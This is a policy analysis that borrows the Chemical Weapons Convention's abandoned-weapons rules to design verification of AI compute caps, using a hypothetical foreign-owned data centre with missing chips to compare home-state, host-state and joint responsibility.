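Several proposals for AI treaties borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, mostly from its surprise inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests challenge inspections of data centres at short notice when one member suspects another of cheating. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds audits of large data centres and usage logs that cloud firms would tie to verified customers. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), draws on data about 33 arms control treaties to propose a new inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,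 also takes its challenge inspections from the Convention.

None of them uses the rules on abandoned weapons, and no other published proposal appears to. One likely reason is that few countries have needed those rules. NTI lists four that have declared abandoned weapons (China, Italy, Panama and Poland), and Germany has declared some too. The comparison that follows is therefore new and untested.

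These proposals leave open which state should act, the question Japan and China had to answer. Scher and colleagues make each state responsible for AI training by any entity "within its jurisdiction". But a state can claim jurisdiction both over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* A foreign-owned data centre falls under both claims, so the host state and the owner's home state could each say that the other should act.

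### The example

Suppose a firm headquartered in state A owns 100,000 chips, each as powerful as Nvidia's H100, in a data centre in state B. A company from state C rents 20,000 of them. All three states have joined an agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An inspectorate and a council like the OPCW's administer the agreement. In their first declarations, A reports 100,000 chips at the site and B reports 96,000.

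The missing 4,000 chips would have cost about $125 million at 2025 prices and would be enough for a banned run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the cap. The times below scale that figure to larger clusters and are somewhat too short, because real clusters lose efficiency as they grow.

| Chips | Time to reach the draft's cap | Time to reach a cap 100 times higher |
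|---|---|---|
| The missing 4,000 | About 3 days | About 10 months |
| The tenant's 20,000 | About 14 hours | About 58 days |
| All 100,000 | About 3 hours | About 12 days |

The draft's cap is low by current standards, since Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about three times that level. Governments might well choose a higher cap, so the second column matters too.

### Two declarations

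The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both the abandoning state and the territorial state to declare the weapons. Under a similar rule for compute, the host state would report every large cluster on its territory, and the home state would report every large cluster its firms owned abroad.

If the two states reported only totals, the inspectorate would learn that they disagreed but not why. The register in the draft treaty includes serial numbers where available, which would show which 4,000 chips A had listed and B had not. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the chips still being in a customs warehouse or B having left out broken ones. B might also have counted only some types, as Malaysia plans to, covering only chips under American export controls. But somebody might instead have smuggled the missing chips out of the country.

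Two rules in the draft treaty would remove some of the innocent explanations. States must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. If the firm had moved the 4,000 chips lawfully, the inspectorate would already have a notice. If the chips were broken, both states should still have listed them.

A power meter could not show whether the chips were missing, because they would use 2.8 of the site's 70 megawatts and ordinary changes in workload could hide a difference that small. Someone would have to enter the building and read the serial numbers.

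This rule should work better for chips than it did for shells. Japan's army had burned its documents, so Japan's declaration added little to what China already knew. A's firm would have invoices, delivery notes and a live inventory. But having two declarations helps only if they come from separate sources. If B's officials filled in their form by asking the firm, B would be repeating A's figure.

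This could easily happen in Malaysia. Its trade minister, Johari, said in November 2026 that American authorities seeking confirmation "can always check with the government", according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). But his ministry did not know at the time who the operators' Chinese customers were.

The United States now requires monthly reports on some chip shipments. These reports could form part of a home state's declaration, though they would cover only arrivals.

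### Which state is responsible

Under the annex, the Technical Secretariat can establish which state abandoned a shell, and that fact never changes. Chips can be sold, so a compute version of the rules would need a test for the responsible state that still works after a sale. The most practical test is probably where the owner's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The American rule already uses this test for data centre customers, as The National Law Review describes. The test would prevent a firm from choosing which state supervises it by registering a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

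In the example, A is plainly the home state. In practice, investigators may struggle even to find out who runs a site. Richardson and colleagues collected public information, up to late 2024, on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which accounted for 36 percent of the investment. Governments may know more than the public, but Malaysia's experience suggests they often do not.

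Ownership also does not show who broke the cap. If the tenant from C trained an oversized model, A's firm might have helped, ignored it or known nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest using reports to judge who was responsible, because a cloud provider or host government should notice a violation sooner than an international inspector would. A provider would come under suspicion if it failed to report the run, while reporting it would shift suspicion to the tenant.

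That inference is reasonable only if the provider could have seen the run. A tenant who rents whole machines can keep its software private, so the provider's silence would prove little. The agreement would therefore have to specify which logs the provider must keep. It would also have to require C to make its company hand over the code and the model. The weapons rules contain no such duty because chemical shells are not rented. If C refused, A could order its firm to end the lease.

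### Who may start talks, and how quickly

Only the territorial state can call for consultations on destroying abandoned weapons. This suits China, which wants the shells gone. B has less reason to call for talks, which would expose its customs officers if they had let 4,000 chips leave the country. A might want talks if it trusted its firm's figures, but under the same rule it could not demand talks.

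Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a similar problem with challenge inspections, which states have historically not requested when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. In the example, the agreement could open talks whenever two declarations differed by more than 1 percent. The 4 percent gap would then start talks on the day the inspectorate compared the lists. B should also keep its right to call A to talks, because a host that suspects a tenant may have no other way to see the owner's logs.

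The Convention allows 30 days to open talks and 180 days to submit a plan, which would be far too slow for a data centre. Under the draft treaty's cap, the missing chips could complete about ten banned runs before talks had to begin and about 60 before the plan was due. Under the higher cap, they could not finish a run in 180 days, so inspectors would have a chance to find them. But the tenant's 20,000 chips would finish a run four months before the plan was due.

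Shorter deadlines would help only a little, because a tenant can break a cap overnight. The cap needs checks before the run, and the draft treaty has several. A state must report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an airport with scheduled international flights.

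The inspectorate could not order anyone to switch off the 4,000 chips while the two states argued about them, because nobody would know where the chips were. But it could stop new deliveries to the site, or make the firm switch off an equal number of chips until the firm had explained the gap. Baker and colleagues list milder steps to take first, such as a request for clarification and a focused investigation. Their list ends with temporary pauses and partial penalties.

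The numbers in the copied rule don't work for a data centre, but its sequence of report, talks and agreed plan could still suit slower tasks, such as fitting monitoring equipment. Even for these tasks, the rules would need regular revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Convention's 1997 inspection procedures still largely hold because chemical weapons have changed little, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

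### Money, cooperation and extra time

In the compute version of paragraph 15, A would provide all the money, equipment, experts and records needed for the checks. B would provide cooperation, which the agreement could define as entry to the site, visas, customs data, power readings and legal protection for inspectors and whistleblowers. Listing these duties would avoid the arguments that the Convention has left open by not defining "appropriate cooperation".

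In the example, A would therefore pay to recount 100,000 chips and trace the missing ones. But A would also decide how much to spend each year, as Japan does. If the owner paid the inspectorate a fee for each chip in advance, that would remove the yearly decision and protect inspections from late contributions like those that left the OPCW short of money in 2026. The draft treaty would be more exposed to late contributions than the OPCW, because it relies on contributions from members of its Executive Council, at first only the United States and China.

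Staffing the inspectorate is a harder problem than funding it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would struggle to hire such engineers. A could lend some from its own industry, but they would then be checking a firm from their own country, possibly a former or future employer. A could supply money and machines, but the inspectorate would do better to recruit its staff from several countries.

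The annex also lets the host, alone or with the home state, ask the Council for more time. In the example, B might request six more months because A's firm had not finished fitting monitoring devices. China wants the work finished, so needing its signature limits delays. B, however, earns money from the running site and would sign readily, so the same clause would help the owner put off the deadline.

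The clause could still work if chips had to stay off until their monitoring devices were in place. The owner would then lose income for every month of delay. Japan, by contrast, has faced few consequences for its missed deadlines beyond criticism at the OPCW. Extra time makes no sense for the cap itself, because it cannot undo a banned run.

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to every new council decision. An extension for an American-owned cluster in Malaysia would therefore need China's consent, and if China refused, the old deadline would stand. This rule would be stricter than the OPCW's, but it would also let either government use technical requests as leverage.

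### Owners nobody can find, and private deals

Under paragraph 16 of the annex, a country where an unknown or non-member state left weapons may ask for help, but nobody has to give it. If A had never joined the agreement, B would be in the same position, with 100,000 chips on its soil and the records in a country that had no duty to help it.

B would still be better off than a state with unclaimed shells, because it could stop the chips from training anything by cutting their power. The compute rule could therefore be stricter than the Convention's and require the host to keep an unclaimed cluster switched off until some state accepts the home state's duties. But B would lose revenue by obeying. Baker and colleagues suggest preventing such cases by using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states.

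An agreement needs a similar rule for unknown tenants. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the American rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An agreement could treat an unidentified tenant as a banned one. This rule would be harsh on customers with honest reasons for privacy, so it should probably apply only to large rentals.

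Finally, paragraph 18 lets two states make their own arrangement, parts of which can override the annex if the Council approves. The 1999 memorandum shows how useful this can be. A and B could settle which office received inspectors, whose safety rules applied, and how the firm would send logs abroad without breaking B's law. They would also need a broader clause on harm than the memorandum's, which left out the people injured at Qiqihar. A similarly narrow clause for compute might cover injured inspectors but not people harmed by a dangerous system trained at the site.

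Another danger is that A and B could privately agree that the right figure was 96,000 and call the rest a clerical error. Japan and China are unlikely to do this, because China wants every shell counted, but A and B both profit from the site. The council should therefore let A and B agree to add checks but not remove any, and should require them to publish the agreement. C would need a chance to comment, since its company's data would be at stake.

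### Objections to the comparison

B, the host, probably licensed the data centre and may have offered tax breaks to attract it, so the Convention's rule on weapons kept abroad by agreement, which burdens the host more heavily, looks like a closer match. This is a good argument for sharing the cost of inspections. A should still supply the records, because only A can easily compel the firm's headquarters to produce them. B's consent was also limited to a building and an electricity supply, and B may have known nothing about the training that tenants would do there.

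**Inspection has no fixed end.** Japan's duty will end, in principle, but A's would last as long as the data centre. Governments may accept a large bill more easily than a permanent one. Long inspections do have precedents, though. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Routine inspection should also be easier to budget for than digging up an unknown number of shells. Instruments can do much of the work, and the same researchers found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

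**The host wants the data centre to stay.** This is the most serious difficulty with the comparison. China has impatiently pressed Japan for decades, but no host would press an owner that way to accept inspections that might drive investment elsewhere. A host can still cooperate under pressure, as Malaysia has. On 18 November 2026 Johari told data centre operators to comply with the new American restrictions, even though the industry had brought in nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia needs American chips, and a treaty could create similar pressure by cutting off supplies to unmonitored sites.

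Threatening to cut off chip supplies works on hosts, and on owners from countries that do not make advanced chips. But if A were the main supplier, no other state could make that threat, and other members would have to use different pressure, such as sanctions.

The data centre's owner is a private firm, but a state can bind its companies by law, as the United States did in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China have both passed laws obliging their companies to give the government data stored abroad. A could also make handing over records a condition of exporting chips. The draft treaty doesn't require governments to take ownership of data centres. The main weakness is that B might forbid the firm to send data out of the country, leaving it unable to obey both governments. A and B would have to resolve that conflict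 before a dispute began.

Logs and models are secret. A tenant would fear losing its model to competitors, and C would fear giving A a view of its industry. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai raised such a concern about an earlier American draft rule that would have required applicants to disclose sensitive commercial information in a largely one-way process. The risk is smaller for a chip count. Baker and colleagues regard declarations of who owns compute as less sensitive than declarations of what it does.

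For checking the models, Baker and colleagues describe a hardware feature called Confidential Computing. A test program examines encrypted data inside a protected part of the chip and releases only the result, perhaps a pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has used some versions of this feature in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private data analysis. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into the current versions. For now, then, the agreement could require serial numbers and basic usage logs with some confidence, but access to models with much less.

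**The run may be over before inspectors arrive.** Advance approval would stop careless breaches but not a secret run. Afterwards, A could end the lease and C could order its company to delete the model, but nobody could prove that no copy remained. Destroying a shell removes the danger even twenty years late, whereas inspecting a data centre a day late might only establish what had happened. The owner's duty to preserve logs would still matter, because the risk of being caught would deter some tenants.

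Either state may abuse its position. The owner state, for example, might stall by withholding records. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, and that nuclear inspectors may assume the worst when a state refuses. Unlike China, the host state can also stop the danger without the owner state's help, by switching off the site.

B might in turn seize the chips. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a host state can change its rules once they have invested and can no longer move the asset. If B took the chips, it should also take over all of A's duties, and A should still have to hand over the records up to the seizure. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that slow down unless they receive regular permission to run, which would make seizure pointless. The technology is not yet secure enough, and many hosts would refuse to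 build their industry on machines that a foreign government could disable.

### Three ways to divide the job

The agreement could make A mainly responsible, make B mainly responsible, or give each state part of the work. The three systems lead to quite different results for the gap of 4,000 chips and for a banned run by the tenant.

| | Home state leads | Host state leads | Joint duty |
|---|---|---|---|
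| Chip count | A relies on the firm's inventory of 100,000 | B enters and finds 96,000 | The inspectorate compares B's count with A's inventory |
| Missing chips | A may never learn that they have left | B may never learn that they existed | The serial numbers show which are missing |
| Banned run by the tenant | The firm's logs may reveal it, and A can have the lease ended | B can cut the power but probably will not notice the run | The logs may reveal it, and either state can act |
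| Main weakness | A cannot enter the site | B cannot compel the firm's headquarters | Each state can blame the other |

#### The home state leads

The American export rules come closest to this system. They show how far a strong home state can extend its authority abroad, although here that authority depends more on the origin of the chips than on the nationality of the owner.

A treaty built this way would concentrate the work in very few governments. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American companies operate 18 percent of the projects in their data but 48 percent by investment value, which they use as a rough proxy for computing power. American firms account for all the investment linked to known operators in 26 countries, and Chinese firms account for all of it in eight. The United States and China, which are rivals, would therefore supervise much of the world's foreign-owned compute,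 each checking its own companies.

This system would repeat the main problem at Haerbaling, where the state that pays also decides how fast the work goes. It might also repeat the quarrel over San José Island, since a home state could offer help while denying any duty to give it. B would have little reason to search for the missing chips, because the count would be A's job.

#### The host state leads

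The Convention's general rules for companies work much like this, and so does the law that Malaysia is planning. Only the host, B, can enter at any hour, and it does not have to wait for A to act. But B would be checking machines whose records were in another country. It might also have no law that applied, which was Johari's difficulty with Speedmatrix.

Belgium's experience suggests that a host state leading the work can act without anyone's permission because it controls the land, but it pays for a problem that others created and has no foreign government pressing it to hurry. The host of a data centre would also lack information that the owner's home state should have supplied, as China once did with Japan. Poor hosts would be worse off than Belgium, since they might have neither the engineers nor the money to check a site that a foreign firm built.

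#### Joint duty

Under a joint duty, B would let the inspectors in and provide its own count, and A would provide the owner's records. The inspectorate would compare the lists on the day they arrived. B's officers and the inspectors would look for the 4,000 serial numbers at the site and in customs files, while A's firm produced invoices and delivery notes. If the chips were still unaccounted for after a week, deliveries to the site would stop. Both states would be answerable for the result, much as China and Japan, according to the American commentary on the Convention, are each liable for the whole duty to destroy a shell.

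The weapons cases also show how dividing duties could go wrong. Japan refused sole blame for the late excavation plan at Jiamusi. In the Dunhua case, a Japanese court pointed to China's lack of urgency, and the injured boys received nothing. A and B could similarly blame each other for missing chips while a third country dealt with the consequences.

Much of that trouble came from requiring both governments to approve the same step, which a joint duty for compute should avoid wherever possible. B should be able to send inspectors in without asking A, and A should have to deliver the records without waiting for B. The inspectorate could then see which of them had failed to do its part. That is much harder to see under the 2027 plan for Japan's weapons, because many of its tasks need both sides to act.

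Joint duty is the best of the three systems for the example, since it is the only one likely to reveal the missing chips. It has one weakness that the weapons cases do not share, because China gains from exposing Japan's delays, while A and B may both prefer not to know where the chips went. Not knowing would spare B's customs officials a scandal and let A's firm keep its customers. Automatic triggers and independent inspectors would have to supply the pressure that China puts on Japan in the weapons case, and the inspectors would need the right to enter even when neither government had complained.
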